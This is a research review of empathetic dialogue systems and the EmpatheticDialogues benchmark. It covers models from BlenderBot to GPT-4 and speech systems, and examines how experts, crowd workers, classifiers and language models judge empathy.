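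Training only on EmpatheticDialogues was therefore not the best way to make a model seem empathetic in a longer chat. One likely reason is that its conversations end after about two replies, so a model learns little from them about keeping a conversation going. A developer relying on the automatic score, P@1,100, would have chosen the wrong model. The specialist scored 13 points higher than the model trained on BlendedSkillTalk, but the people who talked to them rated the specialist no higher.

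### BlenderBot

In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) trained BlenderBot, a family of generative models with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters. They pretrained the models on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, then fine-tuned them on the same mix of the three older datasets and BlendedSkillTalk.

Fine-tuning lowered the 2.7-billion-parameter model's perplexity on EmpatheticDialogues from 11.06 to 8.32. The largest model had a perplexity of 10.41 before fine-tuning, so a small amount of suitable data again lowered perplexity more than a much larger network did. Fine-tuning also cut the share of the smallest model's replies to ConvAI2 conversations that a classifier flagged as unsafe, from 12.1% to 1.6%. Rashkin and colleagues had suspected that training on Reddit produces a callous tone, and this result fits, though all four fine-tuning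 datasets contributed to the change.

When Roller and colleagues forced the 2.7-billion-parameter model to write at least 20 tokens per reply, judges preferred it to the unconstrained version 83% of the time. The researchers note that a chatbot may not do best by matching the length of human replies.

In the main evaluation, judges compared whole conversations and preferred BlenderBot to Meena, a Google chatbot, as a partner for a long conversation in 75% of cases. They found it more human in 65%. Judges preferred conversations with a version of BlenderBot to conversations between two people 49% of the time, according to *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (2022). None of these judges were asked about empathy, so the results show that the mix made a good chatbot but not what EmpatheticDialogues added.

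BlenderBot still overused common phrases and had shallow knowledge. *There is no rose without a thorn* (2022) adds that BlenderBot tended to echo the user's remarks and forget earlier parts of the conversation, faults that matter to someone describing a bad day.

*BotsTalk* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) removed the human workers from the process. Three sets of models, each trained on one of the older datasets, proposed the next utterance, and a moderator program rejected any proposal that contradicted a persona, topic or situation. The moderator found a contradiction in about half of the utterances. This process produced 300,000 conversations, which human judges preferred to those in BlendedSkillTalk.

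### Prompting replaces training

A large language model can attempt a new task from instructions and a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models for Empathetic Response Generation* (Qian, Zhang and Liu, 2023) cites an early attempt at empathetic response generation by Lee, Lim and Choi (2022), who prompted GPT-3 with example conversations and proposed a new method for selecting them. Qian and colleagues tested GPT-3 and two newer OpenAI models, including the one that powered ChatGPT at the time.

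The prompt described how the original workers had collected the conversations, instructed the model to play the Listener, and included the dialogue so far. Some versions also included one or five complete conversations, drawn at random from the training data. Three annotators rated replies in 100 test dialogues.

| | BLEU-2 | Distinct-2 | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 7.90 | 3.26 | 3.04 |
| BlenderBot | 7.10 | 8.41 | 3.89 |
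| ChatGPT, five examples | 7.85 | 18.29 | 4.64 |

In direct comparisons on empathy, the annotators preferred ChatGPT to CASE 92.7% of the time and the reverse 1.3% of the time. This margin was much wider than any in the earlier comparisons among small systems. ChatGPT also beat BlenderBot, by 74.7% to 7.7%. Qian and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT raised the annotators' standards, because the older systems received lower ratings than in earlier studies.

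ChatGPT did not achieve this by predicting the emotion label more accurately. When Qian and colleagues asked it to infer the Speaker's emotion, it gave the correct label 39.2% of the time, compared with 38.9% for CASE. Much of the work on small systems had gone into raising this accuracy. ChatGPT's result suggests that a model can reply well without choosing correctly between "afraid" and "terrified".

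Qian and colleagues also tried three changes to the prompt. They replaced random examples with conversations similar to the current one, added COMET's predictions about the Speaker, or prompted ChatGPT to identify the Speaker's emotion and situation before replying. The last column gives the share of empathy comparisons each version won and lost against ChatGPT without the change.

| Addition | BLEU-2 | Won / lost |
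|---|---|---|
| None | 6.19 | – |
| Similar examples | 7.07 | 26.3% / 25.3% |
| COMET's guesses | 5.31 | 41.7% / 24.3% |
| Emotion and situation first | 4.99 | 59.3% / 17.3% |

The additions that the annotators liked more had lower BLEU scores. Similar examples made ChatGPT write more like the human Listeners, which raised BLEU, but the annotators showed no preference for the resulting replies. The other two additions made its replies less like the Listeners', and the annotators clearly preferred those replies. Length may explain some of that preference, since in the published example the reply that considers emotion first is also longer than the original.

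### 1,000 raters compare four models with the Listeners

Unlike Qian and colleagues, Welivita and Pu (2024) had annotators rate the human replies, in a much larger study titled *Are Large Language Models More Empathetic than Humans?* They took 2,000 conversations, spread almost evenly over the 32 emotion labels, and kept only the Speaker's first message and the Listener's first reply. GPT-4, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all now several generations old, then answered the same messages.

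Welivita and Pu recruited 1,000 people through the website Prolific and divided them into five groups of 200. Each person rated ten replies, all from the human Listeners or all from one model, without knowing the source. This design avoids the problem that Qian and colleagues suspected, in which an ordinary reply looks worse beside an excellent one. It also lets researchers add a model later by recruiting one more group. But one group may rate more generously than another, so Welivita and Pu balanced the groups by age and gender and checked that they scored similarly on an empathy questionnaire.

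The raters labeled each reply bad, okay or good. In a pilot study, chance-corrected agreement between raters was 0.28 on this three-point scale and 0.18 on a five-point scale. Both figures are low, but averaging 2,000 ratings per source removes much of the noise.

| | Good | Okay | Bad | Good, positive emotions | Good, negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Listeners | 49.3% | 33.6% | 17.1% | 51.5% | 47.5% |
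| GPT-4 | 64.8% | 28.2% | 7.1% | 70.3% | 60.4% |
| LLaMA-2 | 61.0% | 30.4% | 8.7% | 66.2% | 56.8% |
| Mixtral | 59.6% | 30.2% | 10.3% | 64.4% | 55.9% |
| Gemini | 54.1% | 33.6% | 12.4% | 54.6% | 53.6% |

Welivita and Pu report a gain of about 31% for GPT-4, which is the relative increase in good ratings (1,295 against 986). The gap is 15.5 percentage points. Their significance tests treat all 2,000 ratings as independent, although each person supplied ten. Correcting for this would hardly change the result for GPT-4, but it could make the significance of Gemini's lead of under five points borderline.

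One Speaker wrote that their grandmother was still sending them food. The Listener replied that his own mother did the same and added, "I'm a grown man." The rater called this reply bad. GPT-4 said the food showed how much the grandmother cared, and the rater of that reply called it good. The Listener's reply turned the conversation to himself, though it may well have been friendly banter.

### Differences between emotions

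GPT-4's advantage depended heavily on the emotion. The published gains imply these shares of good ratings:

| Emotion label | Human Listeners | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprehensive | 40% | 81% |
| Surprised | 38% | 68% |
| Anxious | 38% | 67% |
| Grateful | 42% | 69% |
| Lonely | 56% | 60% |
| Sad | 57% | 57% |
| Caring | 68% | 65% |

Welivita and Pu found significant gains for more of the positive emotions than the negative ones, and suggest that models need better training data for negative emotions. The table also supports another explanation, because GPT-4 gained most where the Listeners had done badly and little where they had done well. People already know what to say to someone who is sad, but may find it harder to find the right words for someone worried about something that hasn't happened yet.

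However, each percentage comes from only about 60 ratings. Comparing four models with the Listeners on 32 labels takes 128 tests, of which about six would be significant by chance. There were 28 significant results, so some of the differences are real, but only GPT-4's lead on "apprehensive" remains significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. All four models are also compared with the same ratings of the Listeners' replies. If the people who rated the replies to anxious Speakers were harsh, every model would appear better at responding to anxiety, and all four did show a significant gain over the Listeners there.

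### Was the comparison fair to the Listeners?

The models had an advantage over the Listeners. The models' prompt explained cognitive, affective and compassionate empathy, and the raters read the same explanation before they began, so the models had something close to the rating criteria. The Listeners had only a general instruction to be empathetic. In an earlier study by Welivita and Pu, GPT-4 earned better ratings with this prompt than with a basic one.

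The effect of length is harder to assess. The prompt asked for 28 words on average, to match the Listeners. GPT-4's replies averaged 35 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while those of the other three models averaged 53 to 61. GPT-4 got the best ratings with the shortest replies, so length can't explain the order of the models, but it may explain part of their lead over people. Welivita and Pu report an average of 28 tokens for the human replies, but Listeners' messages in the full dataset average only 11.6 words, and punctuation can't account for a difference that large. If the true figure for their sample was nearer 14 tokens, GPT-4's replies were more than twice as long as the human ones.

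The Listeners are also a modest standard, because they were crowd workers chatting briefly with a stranger. The result shows that GPT-4 gave better first replies than these workers, not that it was better than a close friend or a counsellor. However, Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024) report a similar finding from other material in *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*. People who rated replies to posts about work, parenting and relationships consistently found the models' replies more empathic than human ones.

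### When the reference reply is no longer the best reply

Three of the original metrics, perplexity, P@1,100 and BLEU, measure how closely a model matches the Listener's reply. This made sense in 2019, when the Listeners' replies were far better than any model's, so a model that matched them more closely had usually improved. Once a model writes better replies than the Listeners, becoming more like them can make its replies worse.

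BLEU can be badly misleading, as the conversation about the grandmother's food shows. GPT-4's reply has 25 words, and only "to" and "always" also occur in the Listener's reply. Its BLEU-1 is therefore 2/25, or 8 out of 100, and its BLEU-2 is 0 because no pair of neighbouring words matches. A model that repeated the Listener's remark about being a grown man would score 100 on both, even though the rater called that reply bad.

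Longer replies also face a limit that has nothing to do with their content. If the reference has r words and the model's reply has c, at most r of the model's words can match, so

p₁ ≤ r / c

If a reference has 12 words and a reply has 30, precision can't exceed 40%, even if the reply contains the whole reference and adds something useful.

Perplexity has a similar problem. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to a warm question about enchiladas can assign at most 0.1 to the Listener's "nice", so its perplexity can worsen as it becomes more likely to ask the question. Fine-tuning on the Listeners' replies shifts probability back toward replies like "nice", which may partly explain why Sotolar and colleagues' raters preferred Zephyr before it was trained on EmpatheticDialogues.

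These scores still measure how well a model imitates the Listeners, which is a reasonable goal for simulating ordinary small talk, but they can no longer rank strong models by empathy. The Speakers' half of the dataset remains useful for that purpose because it offers many varied stories for a model to respond to, provided that the responses are scored by something other than word overlap.

### Looking inside a small language model

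In an October 2026 study, Bollepally and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B's replies stay close to gratitude and move away from anger. They also used the stories to study how the model processes emotion before it replies. To find where the network represents the Speaker's emotion, they trained a separate emotion classifier at each of its 29 levels (an initial level and 28 layers).

Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked at layer 11, and was nearly as high from layer 8 to layer 17. A classifier that ignored 63% of its inputs scored less than three points lower than one that used them all, so the information about emotion is spread over many entries of the vectors.

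They also trained classifiers to separate two labels at a time, where guessing would be right half the time. The classifier distinguished "lonely" from "furious" with 98.8% accuracy, but "afraid" from "terrified" with only 60.3%, slightly worse than one that used only which words occurred. The overlap between labels that caused problems for the systems of 2019 therefore still causes them for a language model, and probably lies in the data.

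Bollepally and colleagues marked the words in the Speaker's message whose vectors at layer 11 pointed in the direction of the correct emotion. While writing its reply, the model gave each of these words 1.89 times as much attention as the other words, mostly in layers 10 to 15. But the whole message received only 5.8% of the attention, while nearly 80% went to the instructions, the formatting and a marker that opens every text. Attention also doesn't show what caused a reply. A stronger test would be to delete the emotional words, or alter their vectors, and see whether the reply changes. Bollepally and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind.

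Their finding about anger needs some caution because they gave the model only the Speaker's first message, which in this dataset may not show the labeled emotion. For example, "I spent 5 hours baking a cake yesterday" is labeled "furious" but expresses no anger yet. By their measure, the correct emotion was the closest of the ten for only about half of the opening messages, so some replies that seemed to move away from the Speaker's emotion may have had no visible emotion to respond to.

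### Well-liked replies that follow a template

The high ratings of language models raise the question of what they do differently from people. In April 2026, Gueorguieva and colleagues studied this using posts from Reddit rather than EmpatheticDialogues. They divided replies into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing or giving advice, and found that most of the models' replies fit one template. That template matched only 40% of the replies by human writers with a background in psychology and, in a second sample, 6% of those by ordinary Reddit users.

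In the first sample, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 paraphrased the post in at least 97% of their replies, but asked a question in 1–11%. None of the models described an experience of its own, whereas 68% of the Reddit users did.

Among Listeners in EmpatheticDialogues, by contrast, the most common intent was questioning. Part of the difference comes from the setting. A Reddit commenter may reply only once, so the comment has to be complete, while a Listener can ask what happened and respond to the answer. Still, a model that replies like a Reddit commenter in a conversation will give an anxious Speaker advice before the Speaker has explained the problem.

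### Adding a voice

The original workers typed their messages, so the dataset contains no tone of voice. AvaMERG, an extension of EmpatheticDialogues, adds speech to the conversations, and Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ES4R*, used it to train a system that takes speech as input and replies in speech. A common design loses the tone by transcribing the speech and passing only the text to a language model. ES4R instead applies attention to the sound, within each turn and then across turns, before a speech encoder compresses it. The result guides the language model Qwen3-8B toward the relevant parts of the earlier text.

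ES4R chooses its tone of voice with a simple rule. If eₖ is the average energy of turn k, roughly its loudness, and the system is about to speak turn i, it calculates

Δ = (eᵢ₋₁ − e₁) / (i − 2)

It speaks in a comforting style if the energy has fallen since the start, and in an encouraging one if the energy has risen. The rule is easy to understand but does not account for the words, so a Speaker who gets louder from growing anger would also hear an encouraging voice.

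Three researchers who specialise in emotional dialogue compared the written replies in 100 conversations. On empathy, they preferred ES4R to OpenS2S, another speech system, by 59.1% to 9.3%. They did not compare ES4R with Qwen2.5-Omni, the strongest rival on most of the automatic scores. When GPT-5 graded the replies out of ten for empathy, it gave ES4R 8.53 and Qwen2.5-Omni 8.22.

Gao and colleagues also take ES4R's higher BLEU scores as a sign of stronger empathetic expression. Seven years after the original benchmark, those scores still measure overlap with reference replies. The human comparison is better evidence, but it doesn't isolate how much hearing the Speaker helps. Testing that would require the same trained system to answer the same stories twice, once with the original voice and once with a flat one.

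## Who judges empathy, and what they are judging

Once a model can write better replies than the human Listeners, its score depends on who judges those replies. Researchers have used crowd workers, classifiers trained on EPITOME's annotations and, more recently, language models. These judges often disagree, and it is debatable how much of what they reward is empathy.

### How far the judges agree

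*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared experts, language models and crowdworkers as judges of 200 conversations, 50 from each of four datasets. The experts were three communication scholars who also co-wrote the paper. The language models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. The crowd ratings came from the work that introduced each dataset.

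Each dataset has its own framework, or set of questions:

- **EmpatheticDialogues:** the original three questions on empathy, relevance and fluency.
- **EPITOME:** its three mechanisms, applied to replies on Reddit.
- **Perceived Empathy:** nine questions about a written reply to someone's personal story, such as whether it would make that person feel understood.
- **Lend an Ear:** six questions about chats in which a person supports an artificial partner with a problem at work. Three concern good listening and three concern faults, such as giving advice nobody asked for.

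Kumar and colleagues took only conversations about negative emotions, such as sadness, anxiety and shame, from EmpatheticDialogues. They chose ten from the quarter with the highest crowd ratings, ten from the lowest quarter and 30 from the middle. Their results therefore don't cover the happy stories, which make up about half of the dataset, and they concern replies by human Listeners, not models.

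The measure of agreement is weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two judges' scores) / (average squared difference if the scores were paired at random)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. If the squared differences average 1 and would average 2 under random pairing, kappa is 0.5. In the table below, the first column of figures shows the median kappa for the three pairs of experts. The other two show the kappa between the experts' median score and Gemini's score, and between the experts' median score and the crowd's average.

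| Question | Experts with each other | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EmpatheticDialogues:** empathy | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Relevance | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Fluency | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| **EPITOME:** emotional reactions | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Interpretations | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Explorations | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| **Perceived Empathy:** six questions on feeling understood, cared for and so on | 0.55–0.65 | 0.45–0.63 | 0.14–0.20 |
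| Emotional support | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Effort | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| **Lend an Ear:** validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Focus on oneself | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

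On EmpatheticDialogues, the experts agreed moderately about empathy and relevance but much less about fluency. Kumar and colleagues call this framework the least reliable of the four, partly because it treats empathy as a single quality. But fluency is what pulls its average down. The experts agreed about empathy as well as they did about EPITOME's emotional reactions, and much better than about its interpretations. (The published averages for the four frameworks match the figures for only one pair of experts. Averaging all three pairs gives 0.44 for EmpatheticDialogues, still the lowest, and 0.55 to 0.61 for the others.)

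The three ratings also overlap heavily. According to the paper's statistics, any two of them predict more than 90% of the variation in the third. Experts who thought a reply empathetic usually thought it relevant and fluent too, so the three scores provide less separate information than they seem to.

Across all the questions, the experts agreed most on things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and less on whether a reply showed understanding. This is a problem for scoring cognitive empathy, which is judged mainly by understanding.

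### Can a language model replace the experts?

Across all 21 questions, Gemini's median agreement with the experts was 0.60, slightly higher than the experts' 0.58 with each other. Kumar and colleagues conclude that language models are generally reliable where experts are. The comparison favours Gemini, though, because it was compared with the median of three experts' scores, which is steadier than any one expert's score and so easier to agree with. This may be why Gemini agreed with the experts about interpretations much more than they agreed with each other. Gemini's prompt also included a guide to good listening and three examples with the experts' scores, which the crowd workers did not have.

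Gemini agreed less with the experts on EmpatheticDialogues, whose three questions had three of the four lowest agreement figures. The figure for empathy is uncertain because the paper's supplement gives 0.45 instead of 0.35, and 0.55 when Gemini reasoned before answering. GPT-4o and Claude reached only 0.29 without such reasoning. With 50 conversations, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.1, which is too large to determine how close these models come to an expert on this question. The study is still a reason for caution about papers that report a language model's empathy scores to two decimal places.

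### Why the crowd differs

Crowd workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one Lend an Ear chat, the supporter wrote that "we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the partner's trouble as something everyone has. One crowd worker agreed, but the others took it as validating the partner's emotions, encouraging elaboration or demonstrating understanding. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowd workers give credit for good intentions.

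The agreement of 0.15 on empathy in EmpatheticDialogues is low for a benchmark that depends on crowd ratings, but it's unclear who gave the ratings. Kumar and colleagues say that two independent annotators from the original study rated each conversation, whereas Rashkin and colleagues' paper describes ratings of single replies, most of them written by models. *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialogue Responses* (Xu and Jiang, 2024) says that the participants rated each dialogue, and the released data has a column of scores called "selfeval". If Kumar and colleagues used those scores, their two "annotators" were the Speaker and the Listener, and 0.15 measures how far the two participants agreed about their own conversation.

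Averaging many ratings removes most of the random disagreement between raters, but not a bias they share. For example, if raters tended to reward any reply that sounds well-meant, the average would still favour models that rely on stock sympathy.

### Classifiers that overlook the context

An automatic classifier avoids the cost of human raters and always gives the same reply the same score. Sharma and colleagues defined EPITOME's task as judging how empathic a reply is in the context of the message it answers, and their classifier takes both as input. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2023) found in *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context* that the classifier makes little use of the message being answered.

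They built a simple competing method that doesn't use that message. It compares each sentence of the reply with phrases that annotators marked as empathetic, and predicts the level of empathy from the closest matches.

| | Accuracy: EPITOME classifier | Accuracy: rival | F1: EPITOME classifier | F1: rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 79.4% | 88.3% | 74.5 | 59.5 |
| Interpretations | 84.0% | 92.7% | 62.6 | 62.7 |
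| Explorations | 92.6% | 95.3% | 72.6 | 61.5 |

The rival program is more accurate on all three mechanisms, but its F1 scores are clearly lower on two of them. F1 drops when a classifier does badly on a rare level, so matching phrases seems to work mostly for the common levels. The table shows that a program can do well on this test without context, but the original classifier may still use it.

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues inserted a stock phrase into a reply in each of 1,000 Persona-Chat conversations and 1,000 technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. When the phrase was "I'm sorry", "I feel you" or "I know how you feel", the empathy classifier detected an emotional reaction in 997 of the Persona-Chat replies and 992 of the Ubuntu ones. With "Why?", "What happened?" or "Why do you feel like that?", it detected explorations in 969 and 994. With "I feel the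 same way", it detected interpretations in 990 and 989.

Some of these labels are defensible, because "What happened?" is a sensible question for someone whose computer has crashed, but sympathy is out of place in the middle of a chat about software settings. The results lack a comparison with how often the classifier found empathy in the same replies before the insertion. That comparison matters because the classifier had learned only from mental health forums and might misread other material anyway. It didn't find empathy everywhere, however, and with a mixture of three phrases for interpretations, it found interpretations in only 444 of the Ubuntu replies.

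Lee and colleagues suggest testing context with examples such as answering "I got promoted!" with "That's terrible, I'm sorry." A classifier that responds mainly to the apology would credit this reply with an emotional reaction. They did not insert "I'm sorry to hear that", the most common stock phrase in the earlier experiments, but it would probably have the same effect. EPITOME scores can therefore miss the error that matters most on EmpatheticDialogues, a reply that sounds empathetic but expresses the wrong emotion.

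Retraining has not removed the classifier's other weaknesses. In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), a retrained version reached 82% accuracy on interpretations but an F1 of only 0.56. Its confidence was also off by about ten percentage points on average. Such errors would matter in a system like EmpRL, which multiplies three of these probabilities to get its reward.

An alternative is to prompt a language model. Xu and Jiang found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 had an F1 of about 45 on EPITOME's Reddit data, compared with 77 for a fine-tuned Flan-T5. But both models were scored against crowd workers' labels, and Kumar and colleagues' experts agreed with those workers only weakly about interpretations. Fine-tuning teaches a model to copy the annotators, including their mistakes. Gemini's much better agreement with the experts suggests that a current language model, given clear instructions,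 may be the better judge.

### Is it empathy that the score measures?

Judges who agree with one another might still be measuring the wrong thing. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing*, argue that the field has reduced empathy to recognising an emotion and replying in a matching tone. Of the 48 papers they reviewed, 28 defined empathy vaguely, only by implication or not at all. The most common evaluation method, used in 19 papers, was a single rating that covered only emotional empathy. Eight papers rated several aspects, both emotional and cognitive.

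The papers on EmpatheticDialogues, MoEL and MIME are among the 19. So is the CEM paper, although Lahnala and colleagues list it as an example of a thorough definition. CEM was designed to model cognitive empathy, but by this classification its human evaluation covered only emotional empathy.

Cognitive empathy requires some work from the listener. In one theory the review describes, the listener considers how pleasant the situation is for the other person, how much effort, attention and control it involves, who is responsible, and how certain the outcome is. Someone who has just been promoted may be pleased but unsure they can do the new job. The reply "Congrats! That's great!" acknowledges only the pleasure.

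Lahnala and colleagues also give an example from a counselling handbook. A patient who has had a heart attack is avoiding exercise and says that feeling pain is frightening. The counsellor answers, "It reminds you of your heart attack." This reply shows that the counsellor understands where the fear comes from, although it neither names nor expresses an emotion. A rater looking for warmth might give it a low score.

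The criticism applies more strongly to systems that copy the Speaker's emotion than to the original rating question, which asked about understanding the Speaker's feelings. Lahnala and colleagues describe cognitive empathy as inferring another person's mental state, which surely includes feelings, so the question covers part of cognitive empathy but leaves out the person's situation and point of view. Lee and colleagues add in their 2024 survey that when empathy is rated with a single score like this, other researchers can't reproduce the result.

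Lahnala and colleagues propose shifting the field's effort toward training counsellors, doctors and students, for example with simulated patients for practising how to break bad news. A measure that ignored cognitive empathy would quickly prove inadequate for this training, because trainees need to know what they have misunderstood.

### What emotion labels teach a model

In *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, Lahnala and colleagues looked for practical consequences of these differences in definition. If two tasks both involve empathy, learning one should help a model learn the other. They added small layers to RoBERTa and trained only those layers, first on one of 18 tasks and then on another. They tried all 306 ordered pairs and compared each result with that of training on the second task alone.

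Significant improvements were rare, and significant losses were much more common. The results below are for models that first learned to predict the emotion labels in EmpatheticDialogues. The first two measures of empathy or distress are correlations with human scores, and the rest are F1 scores.

| Second task | Trained on this task alone | Trained on emotion labels first |
|---|---|---|
| Distress in essays about news | 0.71 | 0.79 |
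| Empathy in condolences on Reddit | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Emotion in essays about news | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| EPITOME: emotional reactions | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| EPITOME: interpretations | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| EPITOME: explorations | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Learning the emotion labels helped a model recognise emotion and distress in other writing, but not empathy in a reply. Some of these differences may be noise, especially for the condolences, which number only about 1,000. Most of the other tasks also lowered the EPITOME scores. Still, one would expect this pattern if a model learns about the Speaker from the labels but very little about how to listen.

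Two of the researchers also rated each task on how detailed its definition of empathy was and how directly its labels reflected that definition. The two tasks based on the original EmpatheticDialogues data, predicting the emotion and telling the Speaker from the Listener, had the lowest overall ratings of the 18. Differences between tasks in these two qualities were the best predictors of whether training on one would help with another. The amount of data and the similarity of the texts were much weaker predictors.

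Lahnala and colleagues take this as evidence for precise definitions with several components. It supports using such definitions to build training data, but it is less decisive about measurement, because a narrow test could measure one aspect of empathy very well and still not help with the other 17 tasks.

### Asking the people in the conversation

One defence of the benchmark is that Rashkin and colleagues only wanted to know whether a chatbot acknowledges implied feelings, and their rating question fits that purpose. On this view, the objection applies mainly to later papers that treat the score as a measure of empathy in general.

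Another defence is that a person who wants comfort needs to feel understood, whatever an expert would say about the reply. Kumar and colleagues found some support for this in the Perceived Empathy data, where the people who had shared their stories also rated how the replies made them feel. The weighted kappa between their ratings and the crowd's was 0.33, compared with 0.11 for the experts'. Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowd and the recipients may both simply be generous. Weighted kappa also falls when one judge marks harder than another, even if both rank the replies in the same order, so the experts may have understood the recipients better than 0.11 suggests.

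However, this is an argument for asking the recipient, whereas the benchmark relies on onlookers. Omitaomu, Tafreshi and colleagues (2022) collected both kinds of judgement in *Empathic Conversations*. Pairs of workers read a distressing news article, reported their own empathy and distress, and chatted about the article for at least 15 turns. Each worker then rated their partner's empathy from 1 to 7. Later, three workers rated the empathy of every turn.

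The onlookers' ratings correlated at only 0.13 with the partners' ratings, and did not correlate significantly with the empathy people reported feeling. Self-reports also correlated weakly with partners' ratings, at 0.125 for the person who opened the conversation and 0.35 for the other. How much people used pronouns predicted their partner's rating better than either onlookers' ratings or self-reports did, with a correlation of 0.47. Omitaomu and colleagues attribute this to people relating the news to their own lives.

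Unlike in EmpatheticDialogues, the person suffering in these 500 conversations was someone in the article, not one of the two people chatting. Talking about oneself may seem empathetic when two people discuss a stranger's misfortune, but Lend an Ear treats it as a fault when the partner has the problem. The weak correlations are therefore a reason for caution about onlookers' judgments, but they do not show how inaccurately onlookers would judge a Listener.

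Xu and Jiang also used outside raters, but split the empathy score into separate ratings. They studied 1,833 customer service conversations from a company's records. For one message in each, raters marked which of 16 intents it contained, such as apologising or explaining, and scored it from 1 to 5 for engagement, understanding, sympathy and helpfulness. The raters also rated how satisfied they would have been as the customer.

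| Quality | Correlation with satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.58 |
| Engagement | 0.41 |
| Understanding | 0.40 |
| Sympathy | 0.10 |

Messages that expressed sympathy scored higher for sympathy than other messages (3.48 compared with 3.04), but almost the same for helpfulness (3.87 and 3.86). A single empathy score would hide this difference. The correlations may be too high, since the same people rated both the message and their imagined satisfaction. Sympathy also probably matters more to a grieving friend than to someone with a billing problem. But asking the same questions separately could still show whether a chatbot that comforts Speakers also understands them.

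Asking the original EmpatheticDialogues Speakers would be better still, but they can't say how a new model's reply would have made them feel. Researchers would need new Speakers to talk to each model and rate it, as in the BlendedSkillTalk experiments. But different models would then respond to different stories, so it would take many more conversations to tell whether a higher rating came from a better listener or an easier Speaker.
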